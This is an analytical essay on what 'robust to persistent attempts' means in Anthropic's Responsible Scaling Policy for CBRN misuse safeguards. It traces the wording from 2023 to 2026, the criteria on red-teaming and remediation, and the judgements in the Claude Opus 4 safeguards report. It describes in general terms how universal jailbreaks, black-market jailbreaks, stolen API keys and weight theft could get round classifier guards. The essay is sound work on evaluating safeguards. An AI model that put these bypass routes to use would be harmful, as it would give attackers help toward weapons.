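# What "robust to persistent attempts" should mean as a test of AI misuse safeguards

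## The phrase, its seven criteria and what it leaves open

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has published a Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. The policy commits the company to having certain safety measures in place before it trains or releases a model capable of catastrophic harm. From October 2024 to February 2026, it included a rule for any model that could help a novice build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, or that Anthropic could not show to be well short of this ability. The company could offer such a model to the public only with safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question".

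Suppose a skilled tester breaks the safeguards after two weeks of work. The model stays off the market under a strict reading of the phrase, but goes on sale under a looser one, which counts two weeks of skilled work as evidence that the safeguards are robust.

Anthropic calls the capability level that triggers the rule the CBRN-3 threshold. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model crosses this threshold when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. An appendix has "or" where the main text has "and", so a model that helped only with production would cross the threshold in the appendix but arguably not the one in the main text. To assess a model, Anthropic compares what attackers could achieve with full access to it against what they could achieve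 with the online resources of 2023. It assumes the attackers have funding and up to a year, but start with no specialist training. The company admitted that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold, and it kept a confidential list of the capabilities that worried it.

Above the threshold, a stricter set of safeguards applied, which Anthropic named AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). One part, the ASL-3 Security Standard, protects the model's weights (its numerical parameters) from theft. The other, the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, protects against misuse through the ordinary product, and its overall test is whether the safeguards are "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse.

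### Jailbreaks, guards and uplift

Suppose a public library trains its chatbot not to reveal the endings of detective novels. A reader who gets it to name the murderer in one novel has found a jailbreak, which is an input or strategy that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. If the same strategy works on most of the library's detective novels, it is a universal jailbreak. This does more damage because the reader can post the method online, where anyone can use it to learn most of the endings.

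The library might respond with a classifier guard, a separate model that reads each question and reply in real time and cuts the reply off when a culprit's name is about to appear. To test the guard, the library could pay a few puzzle champions to spend a week trying to extract endings, and record how many they got and how long they took. Authorised attempts like these, made to measure safeguards, are called red-teaming.

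Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm from using a model, measured against a stated baseline. For the library, it would be the number of endings a reader learns in an afternoon with the chatbot, minus the number the same reader could have found in reviews and on fan sites. The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline includes another library's chatbot that freely reveals endings, the uplift may fall to zero.

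A helpful-only model is a version without refusal training or classifier guards. The library would keep such a copy away from readers and use it to measure how many endings the chatbot could reveal without safeguards. Anthropic tests for dangerous capabilities in much the same way. It committed to running those tests on models without the safety training that could hide what they can do, because it assumes that attackers may jailbreak a model or steal its weights.

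### The seven criteria

Anthropic had to satisfy seven criteria to claim that its safeguards passed the overall test. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) says that safety case methods inspired this way of judging safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting, and engineers make each one for a particular installation and use. This origin explains why most of the criteria in version 2.2 of the policy require an argument or a demonstration and none contains a number.

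1. Threat modelling. Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the threats, and the routes by which an adversary could put the deployed system to catastrophic use, and it had to keep the map up to date.
2. Defence in depth. The safeguards had to come in layers, each able to catch attempts that slip past the one before. In non-binding plans from October 2024, Anthropic described four: access controls, real-time classifiers on prompts and replies, slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for detecting new jailbreaks and patching them.
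3. Red-teaming. Tests had to demonstrate that attackers with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous information consistently out of any generally accessible system. Dangerous here means that the information greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other tools they could use.
4. Rapid remediation. Anthropic had to show that it would find and close jailbreaks fast enough to keep the system as a whole from meaningfully adding to an adversary's abilities. Its examples included quick patches, referral to law enforcement and the retention of logs.
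5. Monitoring. The company had to state in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk, and then review the system's performance on a reasonable schedule. Reports from a jailbreak bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they find, could serve as such evidence.
6. Trusted users. Some customers have good reason to want a model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had to set criteria for admitting them, and to demonstrate that vetting, access controls and logs gave equivalent assurance in place of the missing safeguards.
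7. Third-party environments. Where a partner company runs the model on its own systems, Anthropic had to document how the model would still meet the other criteria.

The criteria on red-teaming and remediation come closest to setting a condition that safeguards could fail, and most of the argument in later disputes is about them. The red-teaming criterion has several qualifications. The word "consistently" means that safeguards can pass even if an attacker gets one lucky answer. The restriction to generally accessible systems excludes trusted users, who have a separate criterion. The word "realistic" excludes anyone with better access or more money than a plausible attacker would have, but the criterion doesn't define how much that is.

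In a footnote to this criterion, Anthropic declined to specify how many hours testers should spend, what level of access they should have, or what result counts as a pass. It explained that a principled pass mark depends on other things, such as the quality of monitoring and the speed of the response to jailbreaks.

Suppose, for illustration, that somebody finds a new universal jailbreak once a month. The exposure window is the time between a jailbreak reaching attackers and being fixed. If Anthropic fixes each jailbreak within a day, attackers have a working method about 3 per cent of the time; if it takes two weeks, they have one nearly half the time. The red-teaming result is the same in both cases (the safeguards break once a month), but it would be odd to give both the same mark. The footnote is therefore defensible as engineering, but it makes the safeguards depend more on monitoring,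 because the company can fix a jailbreak within a day only if it hears about it. If an attacker finds one and keeps it secret, the exposure window lasts until somebody notices.

In the second half of the footnote, Anthropic warned that red-teaming tests might be difficult or impossible to pass if a company releases a model's weights or lets untrusted users fine-tune it without moderation. This is because fine-tuning, or further training a finished model on new data, can probably remove safeguards easily. In practice, the standard suits models that stay on servers under the developer's control.

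### How the wording arrived, and how long it lasted

The phrase entered the policy with version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) has the same overall test, seven criteria and footnote, though the footnote is numbered 11 instead of 10. It also has the weapons threshold, but without the label CBRN-3. In the changelog, the company called its new ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" than those of 2023. They stated the result that safeguards should achieve instead of listing specific safeguards, because the company wanted to be able to change its methods as it learned more. But somebody now has to judge whether the safeguards achieve that result, whereas almost anybody can check a list of measures.

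In March 2025, version 2.1 added a higher weapons threshold that covers help to state programmes, and split the threshold for automated AI research in two. In May, version 2.2 narrowed the range of insiders the company had to protect its model weights from. Anthropic recorded no change to the Deployment Standard in either version. The wording then stayed in place until version 3.0, which Anthropic describes as a comprehensive rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026.

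### Who decides

The criteria call for judgment, so the decision procedure matters more than it would under a numerical standard. Under version 2.2, staff first compile a Safeguards Report, which documents the measures, argues that they satisfy the standard and recommends what to do about release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for ensuring that the company designs and carries out the policy properly, then decide whether the safeguards suffice. If they want to go ahead, they must first send their decision, the report and any feedback on it to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The procedure does not require either body to agree before the release. The company must revisit and re-approve the safeguards at least once a year.

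The policy provided little outside scrutiny of whether the safeguards were robust, where it would matter most. Anthropic committed to commission a third-party review roughly every year, but the review would cover only whether the company had followed its own procedures, not "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that a Safeguards Report existed and had gone to the right people without judging whether the safeguards were robust. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the decisions, would "likely" seek internal and external feedback before deciding high-stakes questions. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgment of either of them and try to clarify it in the next version, so the people who judged whether Anthropic had met the standard also decided what the standard meant.

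If Anthropic failed to show that its safeguards were robust, its written policy required it to restrict the model. It would first use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some replies or handing one subject over to a weaker model. If those were not enough, it would have to replace the model with a less capable one. The policy also said Anthropic could lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, on the ground that Anthropic's addition to the total risk would then be small.

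The procedure produced its first release, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents activating the protections as a precaution. The model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on proxy tests for weapons work, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried before. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, but it had not established that it had. The policy allowed Anthropic to apply a higher standard than it was sure it needed, and the company said at the launch that it might relax the protections if further testing showed the model was below the threshold.

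Anthropic declared the standard met. It also conceded in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the redacted public version of the document that the procedure calls for, that there may be several reasonable ways to interpret the robustness requirement. It adopted one based on significant obstacles to the most likely paths to harm.

### Attacker, jailbreak, help

Readers of the standard disagree on three points, and the first is who the attacker is. For the theft of model weights, Anthropic listed criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and untargeted state programmes as in scope, and excluded state programmes aimed specifically at the company and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. The Deployment Standard has no such list. According to a summary table, the ASL-3 standards protect against non-state adversaries, which sets an upper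 limit on the attacker, and the red-teaming criterion adds the word "realistic". The novice with funding and a year to spend comes from the definition of the threshold, but Anthropic did not say whether red-teamers should imitate that person or somebody much better at breaking safeguards, or whether "persistent" means trying for an evening or for the whole year.

It is also unclear whether a single universal jailbreak means that a system fails the standard. If a tester can find one with realistic resources, the system appears to fail the red-teaming criterion, since a universal jailbreak gives consistent access by definition. Yet the remediation criterion would have no purpose unless jailbreaks sometimes occurred in systems that still meet the standard. In the changelog for version 2.2, the company explained a change in its security rules by saying that its CBRN-3 threat models involve large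 numbers of users with access to unguarded models, and that it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to bring this about. If that is the concern, a jailbreak in general circulation would be far worse than one known only to a tester, but none of the seven criteria distinguishes between them.

The amount of help that counts is just as unsettled. A model reaches the threshold when it "significantly" helps a novice. Red-teaming fails if attackers can get information that "greatly" increases their abilities, and remediation has to keep the system from "meaningfully" increasing them. Anthropic did not say how these three degrees compare. The baselines also differ. The threshold compares the model with the online resources of 2023, which Anthropic admitted is hard to do in practice. The red-teaming criterion compares it with other available tools, a category that grows whenever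 a rival releases a capable model. A jailbreak could therefore give a novice far more help than the internet of 2023, but hardly more than another company's current chatbot.

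## The reading that capable testers must fail

Version 1.0 of the policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, contained a plainer test than the one Anthropic adopted in October 2024. It required every form in which Anthropic offered an ASL-3 model to "pass intensive expert red-teaming" for catastrophic risks. When it announced the policy, Anthropic promised not to deploy such a model if world-class red-teamers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse, and noted that this went further than promising to carry out red-teaming. People who hold the no-bypass reading take "robust to persistent attempts" to mean much the same thing. They think safeguards meet the standard only if capable testers try to get dangerous help from the model and fail.

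### The pass condition of 2023

Under the detailed measures in version 1.0, world-class experts working with prompt engineers (people practised in wording requests to a model) had to attack the system thoroughly and fail to extract information that "significantly enables catastrophic misuse". Anthropic said to judge the information by its sophistication, accuracy, usefulness and detail, and by how often testers could get it. So even the 2023 test allowed some jailbreaks, as long as they didn't yield dangerous help. A tester who got one vague paragraph in 200 attempts would not have stopped the release, but one who reliably got accurate, detailed answers would have.

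Testers were to face the system as users would, with refusal training and misuse detection in place. Anthropic expected each subject to need at least many dozens of hours of work by specialists in that threat, not students or generalists. The subjects had to include cybersecurity as well as extreme CBRN risks. Anthropic also suggested controlled experiments to compare how well people about as skilled as real attackers did with and without the model. If customers could fine-tune the model or download its weights, testers had to attack it by those routes too.

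Anthropic was inconsistent about how strict this standard was. In one passage of version 1.0, it committed not to deploy until thorough red-teaming "finds no risk of catastrophe", which no test could establish. The announcement's "meaningful" risk is a lower bar, and "significantly enables" is arguably lower still. "Significantly enables" is the best phrase to use in holding the company to its 2023 text, because it appears in the list of measures, while the other two come from summaries.

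The criteria of October 2024 kept the outline of this test and changed most of its terms.

| | September 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose failure counts | World-class experts in the specific threat, with prompt engineers | Attackers with realistic access and resources |
| Least effort | At least many dozens of hours per subject, as an expectation | None stated |
| Result needed | Testers fail to extract information that significantly enables catastrophic misuse | Attackers are highly unlikely to get, consistently, information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe |
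| Subjects | At least extreme CBRN risks and cybersecurity | The capability that triggered the standard, in practice CBRN weapons |
| Time to fix a jailbreak | Prompt, for example half the time in which catastrophe could realistically occur | Fast enough to keep the system from meaningfully adding to an adversary's abilities |

Anthropic also changed how it treats rival models. A footnote to version 1.0 excluded other companies' language models from the baseline for deciding whether Anthropic's own model still needed ASL-3 measures. Anthropic wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and reasoned that a dangerous model of its own would not be acceptable just because a rival had one. The 2024 red-teaming criterion has no such exclusion.

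### The case for a pass-or-fail test

The argument starts from the size of the harm. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the ASL-3 standard as sufficient for many models with which even a low rate of misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model and not possible without it. A bank can accept that its filters miss a few fraudulent payments in every thousand because it can refund the victims, but nobody can reverse an epidemic. Patching a jailbreak also doesn't take back the answers an attacker has already saved, so the safeguards have permanently failed against that attacker.

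Attackers can copy a jailbreak that someone else finds, so their average chance of finding one is a misleading measure of risk. If 300 people each have an independent 1 per cent chance of finding a universal jailbreak, each will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, and anyone who succeeds can post the method for the others to use. The risk therefore depends on how the best or luckiest attacker does, so it makes sense to test with world-class experts even if the people the company worries about are much less skilled.

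Attackers also choose where to attack. If a company's chat product resists every attempt but its fine-tuning service does not, they will use the fine-tuning service. This is a good reason for the 2023 rule that each deployed form of the model must pass separately.

People who hold this reading also want a test that outsiders can check. *The current state of RSPs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a thought experiment called the LeCun test, after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts the warnings of catastrophe. In it, another developer adopts a copy of the policy and puts someone in charge who thinks the safety concerns are mostly nonsense. If the policy is well written, the developer should still behave safely, or at least fail visibly. The sceptic could write a plausible safety argument for almost any system, but would find it harder to claim that experts can't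 break the safeguards after a stranger has publicly broken them.

An outsider can refute a claimed pass by producing a jailbreak, though a specialist still has to judge whether the answers were dangerous, and nobody should publish them. But an outsider can't confirm a pass, because the developer picks the testers, decides how long they work and keeps the transcripts. Anthropic also did not define "world-class", "thoroughly" or "significantly" in version 1.0, so a sceptical executive could hire mediocre testers, call them world-class and report that they had failed.

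A hard condition might also give the company a reason to do the safety work. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic argued that having to pause would push it to solve safety problems, since solving them would let it carry on scaling. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) reports some success in encouraging stronger safeguards and gives the ASL-3 deployment standard as an example. But this doesn't show that the strict wording was necessary, because either version could have supplied the incentive. Anthropic was already scaling up its research on classifier guards in May 2024, under the 2023 wording, and activated the ASL-3 protections a year later, under the looser one.

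### Critics of the later wording

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, compared the two versions when the second came out. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), he wrote that the deployment measures had become "more meta", meaning that Anthropic now promised something like a safety case instead of particular measures. He thought this was acceptable, because it is hard to work out in advance what the right safeguards are and how to verify them. But he also thought the change did little to constrain Anthropic and made the decision procedure much more important. He thought that procedure had little substance, and that a more ambitious one would have involved strong third-party auditing.

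In the comments on Stein-Perlman's post, one reader reported that a member of SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, had called the new policy weaker and vaguer than the old one. Another commenter agreed that the ASL-3 deployment standard was weaker, and said that the changes did not feel huge but that the new standard did not feel very meaningful either. This commenter thought the weapons threshold had hardly weakened, except perhaps by leaving out moderately sophisticated non-state groups, and doubted that the old policy had ever been precise.

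This complaint is fairly mild, and a comparison of the two texts supports it. Both versions tolerate some jailbreaks, and both let the company judge the result. But Anthropic's wish to focus on outcomes doesn't explain the changes to red-teaming, because a rule that experts must fail already specifies an outcome, without prescribing classifier guards or any other method. A company can keep the minimum hours and the world-class testers and still be free to change its methods.

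Anthropic has a better defence. It wrote in its 2024 reflections that even the methods for assessing whether safeguards work are often difficult to define in advance. Anthropic guessed "many dozens of hours" before it had built the safeguards, and the guess may have been a bad one. That would justify replacing the figure with a better one, but it is less clear that it justifies having no figure.

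Version 3.0 of the policy drew broader criticism in 2026. AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. The AI Now Institute's post *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* quotes the institute's co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, who understood the policy as a pledge to stop building if the tools outstripped the company's ability to keep them safe. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) likewise describes the old policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put the required protections in place.

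These writers describe a promise to stop that covered the whole policy. Such a promise is only as strict as the test that triggers it. Someone could agree with all of them that Anthropic had promised to stop, and still deny that it would have had to stop if a tester succeeded with one jailbreak.

### If testers always get through

Two measures in Version 1.0 suggest that it did not rule out bypasses altogether. It set maximum response times for jailbreaks, requiring Anthropic to promptly mitigate or patch any new one it learned of that could enable catastrophic harm. Anthropic also promised to keep a public channel through which people could privately report such weaknesses. Neither measure would have been needed if Anthropic had expected no bypasses after release.

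Defenders of this reading can answer that the two rules apply at different times. Testers must fail before the release, and the response times cover whatever they miss. Anthropic compared its policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product goes on sale, and those makers still recall products that passed. The answer is sound, but it means the reading sets a condition only for release. Version 1.0 did not oblige Anthropic to withdraw a model whenever somebody later found a jailbreak. It did require Anthropic to be able to restrict access in an extreme emergency that the company couldn't otherwise mitigate.

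Anthropic's example of a prompt response is one that comes within half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur. This example shows why people who hold this reading put so much weight on the test before release. If a novice would need six months to turn the model's help into a weapon, a patch after three months would count as prompt. But it would do nothing about a novice who had copied out every useful answer on the first afternoon, as one might.

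A condition on release day has its own weakness, because Anthropic set no limit on how often it could repeat the test. Suppose testers have an 80 per cent chance of breaking a system in each round, and the company patches whatever they find without making the system harder to break overall. The chance of at least one clean round in five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. The company could then release a system that the next team would probably break. To prevent this, people who read the 2023 text as a release-day condition would have to add a rule to it, perhaps that the company must publish the number of failed rounds or use new testers for the last round.

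The practical objection is harder to answer. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its safeguards report included an appendix on an uplift trial that used a recently discovered jailbreak, so the company knew of at least one working jailbreak when it declared the standard met. If capable testers can eventually get dangerous help from every system, the no-bypass reading forbids all public deployment of models above the threshold until somebody invents much better safeguards, and rivals might not wait. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave competition as its reason in 2026 and argued that following its old principle blindly would not make the world safer.

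People who hold this reading reply that this is what the commitment meant, and that if no system can pass, the technology isn't ready for sale. Aviation regulators don't certify an unsafe aircraft just because every manufacturer's design has the same fault. In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models outstripped its ability to comply with the safety measures. It expected the measures to be "difficult, binding constraints", and promised to manage its finances so it could afford a long delay between training a model and releasing it. During a delay, partners would have kept the models they already had, and a small group of vetted researchers could have used the new one under close supervision.

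Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and advocated the 2026 changes, thinks people took the commitments to be firmer than they were. Writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he pointed out that the company could always revise its policy, and that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself.

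He is only partly right about the 2023 text. It allows revisions with board approval. But the clause on loosening the rules because of someone else's conduct applied to an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, and it required Anthropic to consult governments first. Anthropic did not add the wider exception for rivals without equivalent safeguards until October 2024.

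People who hold this reading therefore have a good case that in 2023 Anthropic meant to accept long delays. Their case that "robust to persistent attempts" means the same thing is weaker, because Anthropic introduced that phrase in the same revision that removed the requirement for world-class experts to fail.

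## Anthropic's reading in 2025: significant obstacles on the likeliest paths

Anthropic first applied the new wording in the safeguards report for Claude Opus 4. It read the standard as requiring it to identify the most salient and likely paths by which AI could help people make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them, and to put significant obstacles on those paths. It counted only the harm that AI adds to what attackers could have done with the tools of 2023. A householder who read "secure against burglars" in the same way would fit good locks to the doors and ground-floor windows and worry little about the roof.

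Anthropic considered and rejected two stricter readings. One would require the company to guard against every path to harm, however unlikely, and the other would require its safeguards to work every time. But many standards lie between significant obstacles and perfect safeguards, and Anthropic argues more convincingly against requiring perfection than for the standard it chose.

### Why Anthropic chose this reading

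Anthropic argued that nobody can put a sound number on the risk. Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires from thousands of fires a year, but there is no such record of novices building weapons with a chatbot's help. The company therefore adopted what it called a largely qualitative interpretation. Later evidence supports its argument. In its announcement *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic wrote that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though it couldn't argue strongly that it was high either. An extensive laboratory trial had left the question open.

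This is a good reason not to demand a figure for expected deaths, but it does not favor "significant obstacles" over other qualitative tests. Some parts of the problem are also quite measurable, such as how long testers take to break the safeguards and how often they succeed.

Anthropic also based its reading on the rest of the policy, whose criteria on remediation and monitoring allow for some breaches. The policy describes its approach to risk as "proportional" and "iterative", and Anthropic thought that extremely restrictive measures would conflict with this approach if their downsides outweighed their benefits and they took effort away from other safety work. It could also have cited a sentence in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) that describes the required safeguards as achievable with enough investment and planning, since safeguards that never fail are probably not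 achievable. But although the remediation criterion allows for breaches, it doesn't specify how many are acceptable.

Finally, when Anthropic made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak. The company says it committed to ending that situation when it defined the standard, because it considered this by far the clearest route to catastrophic misuse. On this account, it met the standard because universal jailbreaks had become significantly harder to develop or obtain.

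The seven criteria mention jailbreaks several times but never universal ones, so Anthropic supplied this purpose later, though it fits the word "consistently" in the red-teaming criterion. Anthropic identifies a path to obstruct but doesn't specify how large the obstacle must be. If finding a universal jailbreak took a competent person a weekend instead of a minute, it might no longer be something almost anyone could do, but few people would call the model robust.

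### A novice who needs weeks of help

Anthropic identified the most likely paths with Deloitte, a consultancy, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and drew on an expert workshop run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In its account of activating the protections, Anthropic says the weapons work demands knowledge and skill, is prone to failure, and is often held up by one or more bottleneck steps. The experts thought AI would add to the risk mostly by helping with long processes that require repeated interactions.

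Anthropic concluded that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The same is true of much harmless work. Someone rebuilding a car engine for the first time can't ask every question on the first day, because many only come up when a part doesn't fit.

To be useful to this attacker, a jailbreak has to work across the questions that come up in the project and leave the model able to give detailed, correct answers. Anthropic calls a jailbreak that does both a "highly effective universal jailbreak", and treats both properties as matters of degree. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said the new measures did not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks or to keep people from getting single facts that are commonly available.

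### The layers of defence

The main new layer was a set of classifier guards, which Anthropic added to its models' existing refusal training. To build them, Anthropic first sorted uses of the model into three categories: prohibited, close to the threat but possibly legitimate, and plainly harmless. It used this list, which it calls a constitution, to generate artificial example requests and replies in each category. It then trained language models on the examples to block harmful exchanges and allow permitted ones.

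Slower classifiers examine traffic afterwards. They catch more because they can use more computing power when no customer is waiting, but they can't stop an answer that has already gone out. Anthropic also pays a bounty to outsiders who find universal jailbreaks, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen API keys (the credentials that let a customer's software use the model). When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can use a language model to write many variations and retrain the safeguards on them. If the jailbreak exposes a more basic weakness, the company may have to design a new defence.

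Some customers, such as legitimate biology researchers, need answers that the guards would block. Anthropic exempts them after staff check the organisation, its record of following the usage policy and its information security. It still monitors these customers and can turn the guards back on.

The guards are meant to make working jailbreaks rare, and most of the other layers are meant to limit how long each one keeps working. That limit matters a great deal if an attacker needs help for months, because they must either find a jailbreak that lasts that long or keep finding new ones, but it matters much less if they can get everything in an afternoon.

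### Seven ways to get help

Anthropic then considered seven variants of the threat and gave a judgement on each.

| How the attacker gets help | Anthropic's judgement | Its main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Uses a highly effective universal jailbreak that anyone can find with an internet search | The most salient and likely variant, but such jailbreaks will rarely be available | They are hard to find, the company expects to notice and close them quickly, and they tend to make answers worse |
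| 2. Finds a private universal jailbreak alone | Unlikely | The attacker would have to find it well before bounty hunters and people who post jailbreaks publicly |
| 3. Gets a private universal jailbreak from someone else, for example on a black market | Unlikely | Every buyer would have to keep it from Anthropic, and the purchase adds a risk of detection |
| 4. Poses as a trusted customer, or steals one's API key | Unlikely | Vetting, monitoring and security requirements |
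| 5. Steals the model's weights | Very challenging for the vast majority of attackers | The ASL-3 Security Standard |
| 6. Uses an unguarded copy that another thief has made widely available | Unlikely | The theft is difficult, and the thief would have to spread the copy without Anthropic finding out and shutting it down |
| 7. Gets significant help by other means, such as harmless-looking questions | Unlikely | The classifiers are designed to block this |

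Anthropic gave another reason for optimism about the public jailbreaks in the first variant. Few users have much motive to attack the guards, because they cover a small range of subjects and people with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption. If the guards blocked something as common as swearing, many more people would look for a way around them.

The case against private jailbreaks is weaker because it assumes that people who search independently tend to find the same flaws. If a system has many flaws, bounty hunters might report twenty and never find the one an attacker is using. Anthropic's partial answer is that training the guards against one type of jailbreak can also protect them against entirely new types. Its monitoring might also catch the attacker. But neither makes it likely that the bounty hunters will have found the attacker's flaw.

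For the seventh variant, Anthropic cites what its classifiers are designed to do, but reports no test in which people tried to assemble dangerous help out of innocent questions.

### Threats outside the main analysis

Anthropic accepted that its protection was weaker against attackers who need only a little help. A novice might get the model to write a good plan in one sitting and then spend months carrying it out alone. The company said it couldn't confidently judge how likely this was, and provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis. It thought anyone with months to spend would benefit far more from continuing advice. It also expected the guards to reduce the risk from short interactions, because they block dangerous requests in conversations of any length, but it was less sure of this.

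Protection was also weaker against weapons that Anthropic had not concentrated on. Anthropic says in a footnote that the guards at first covered only biological weapons, though it was considering extending them to some other CBRN threats. This is hard to reconcile with the historical argument. Anthropic itself says that publicly known universal jailbreaks could still get round the refusal training of most AI models without classifier guards. Somebody who wanted help with a chemical weapon therefore probably faced a much smaller obstacle, although the standard covers chemical weapons too. Anthropic might answer that the danger lay in biology, since Claude Opus 4's stronger performance on tasks about acquiring viruses was one reason it activated the protections. Putting biology first would then be sensible, but it does not show that the model was robust to misuse for chemical, radiological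 or nuclear weapons.

Choosing paths by likelihood can also leave out less likely paths that carry more risk. In its rules for testing whether a model has reached a threshold, Anthropic promises to map the "most likely and consequential" threats, but the two duties of 2025 mention only salience and likelihood. A path that is a tenth as likely as another but would kill a hundred times as many people accounts for ten times the expected deaths. Anthropic did say that its assumptions very probably captured the bulk of the risk, which suggests that it considered consequences, but it published no comparison of the paths.

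Anthropic expected its first implementation to be imperfect, and said it had not achieved "total assurance" against the threats it was most worried about.

### Whether "highly unlikely" is a stronger test

The red-teaming criterion requires tests to show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. This looks harder to satisfy than a duty to put up significant obstacles, since an attacker who can keep trying undisturbed may well get past a significant obstacle.

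The policy's text supports the stronger test. Anthropic had to satisfy all seven criteria, so a general interpretation of the phrase can't replace any of them. According to the October 2024 changelog entry, generally accessible systems must still pass "intensive red-teaming". The stated purpose of the safeguards was to reduce risk to acceptable levels, and an obstacle can be significant without reducing risk that far.

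A defender of Anthropic can reply that the two tests differ less when the attacker needs many answers. Suppose a novice needs 30 answers, has a 90 per cent chance of getting each, and can't try again after a failure. The chance of getting all 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent, so a small obstacle to each answer becomes a large obstacle to the project. But real attackers can try again, and the calculation assumes that each success is independent of the others. With a universal jailbreak, an attacker who gets one answer will probably get the next. The reply therefore works only if universal jailbreaks are very hard to get, which the red-teaming had to show.

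Anthropic cites two kinds of evidence for this criterion. The first is human red-teaming of earlier versions of the safeguards, including a public challenge in which a handful of skilled testers got answers to every question after dozens of hours each. If it took skilled people that long, a novice working alone would very probably fail. The second is testing of the versions it was about to release. In automated tests, these blocked a larger share of previously successful attacks than an earlier version did.

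Both bodies of evidence apply only indirectly to the system that went on sale. The public challenge was about chemical weapons, while the guards on Claude Opus 4 covered biological ones. Anthropic warned that the product's guards might be less robust than those in the challenge because they were smaller and were meant to produce fewer mistaken refusals. It added that some questions are easier to jailbreak than others, and that attackers will learn. The automated tests used known attacks, but a persistent attacker will try new ones. Testers found several working jailbreaks before release. Most, but not all, produced much worse answers than an unguarded model would give. Anthropic said it had effective fixes for all of these jailbreaks.

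Anthropic did not say that the red-teaming was sufficient proof by itself, and the policy didn't clearly require it to be. Because the pass mark depends partly on monitoring and patching, the company could reasonably count those too, but they had hardly any record on the day of release. None of the seven judgements in the table is as strong as "highly unlikely". Anthropic showed that it had put significant obstacles in the way of a novice trying to build a biological weapon. It made a plausible case for the stronger claim, but the criterion requires it to demonstrate that claim.

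Even the weaker claim may be less reassuring than it sounds. A commenter on Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* thought that Anthropic might well have satisfied its commitment, but that jailbreaking would still be only a minor inconvenience to anyone serious about building a biological weapon. The commenter admitted to spending only about five hours thinking about jailbreak resistance, so this is not strong evidence about the safeguards. But the complaint is coherent, because an obstacle can be significant compared with earlier ones and still be small compared with the rest of the attacker's project.

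Anthropic promised to keep checking its case after the release. It listed what it would monitor, including the number of public jailbreaks, the black-market price of jailbreaks and the length of access a novice needs. If a change materially weakened the argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. For most items on the list, though, Anthropic did not say at what level it would consider the standard no longer met, and it described its possible responses as illustrations "rather than commitments".

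### Anthropic as judge of its own standard

Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it, tested its product against that interpretation and announced that the product had passed. The policy allows this because the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive can decide what ambiguous passages mean.

The timing strengthens the objection. Anthropic published its interpretation in the same document as the verdict, when it already knew the test results, so readers could suspect that it chose the standard to fit them, even if the standard is fair. Anthropic could have avoided this by putting the two duties into version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect in the same month as the release.

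Anthropic also had a stake in the result, since failing the standard would have meant restricting the model. Karnofsky, who worked on the safeguards report, describes this kind of pressure in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, mainly in preparing for the higher thresholds, which could have forced a pause. During those preparations, he felt enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he wished it weren't in that position.

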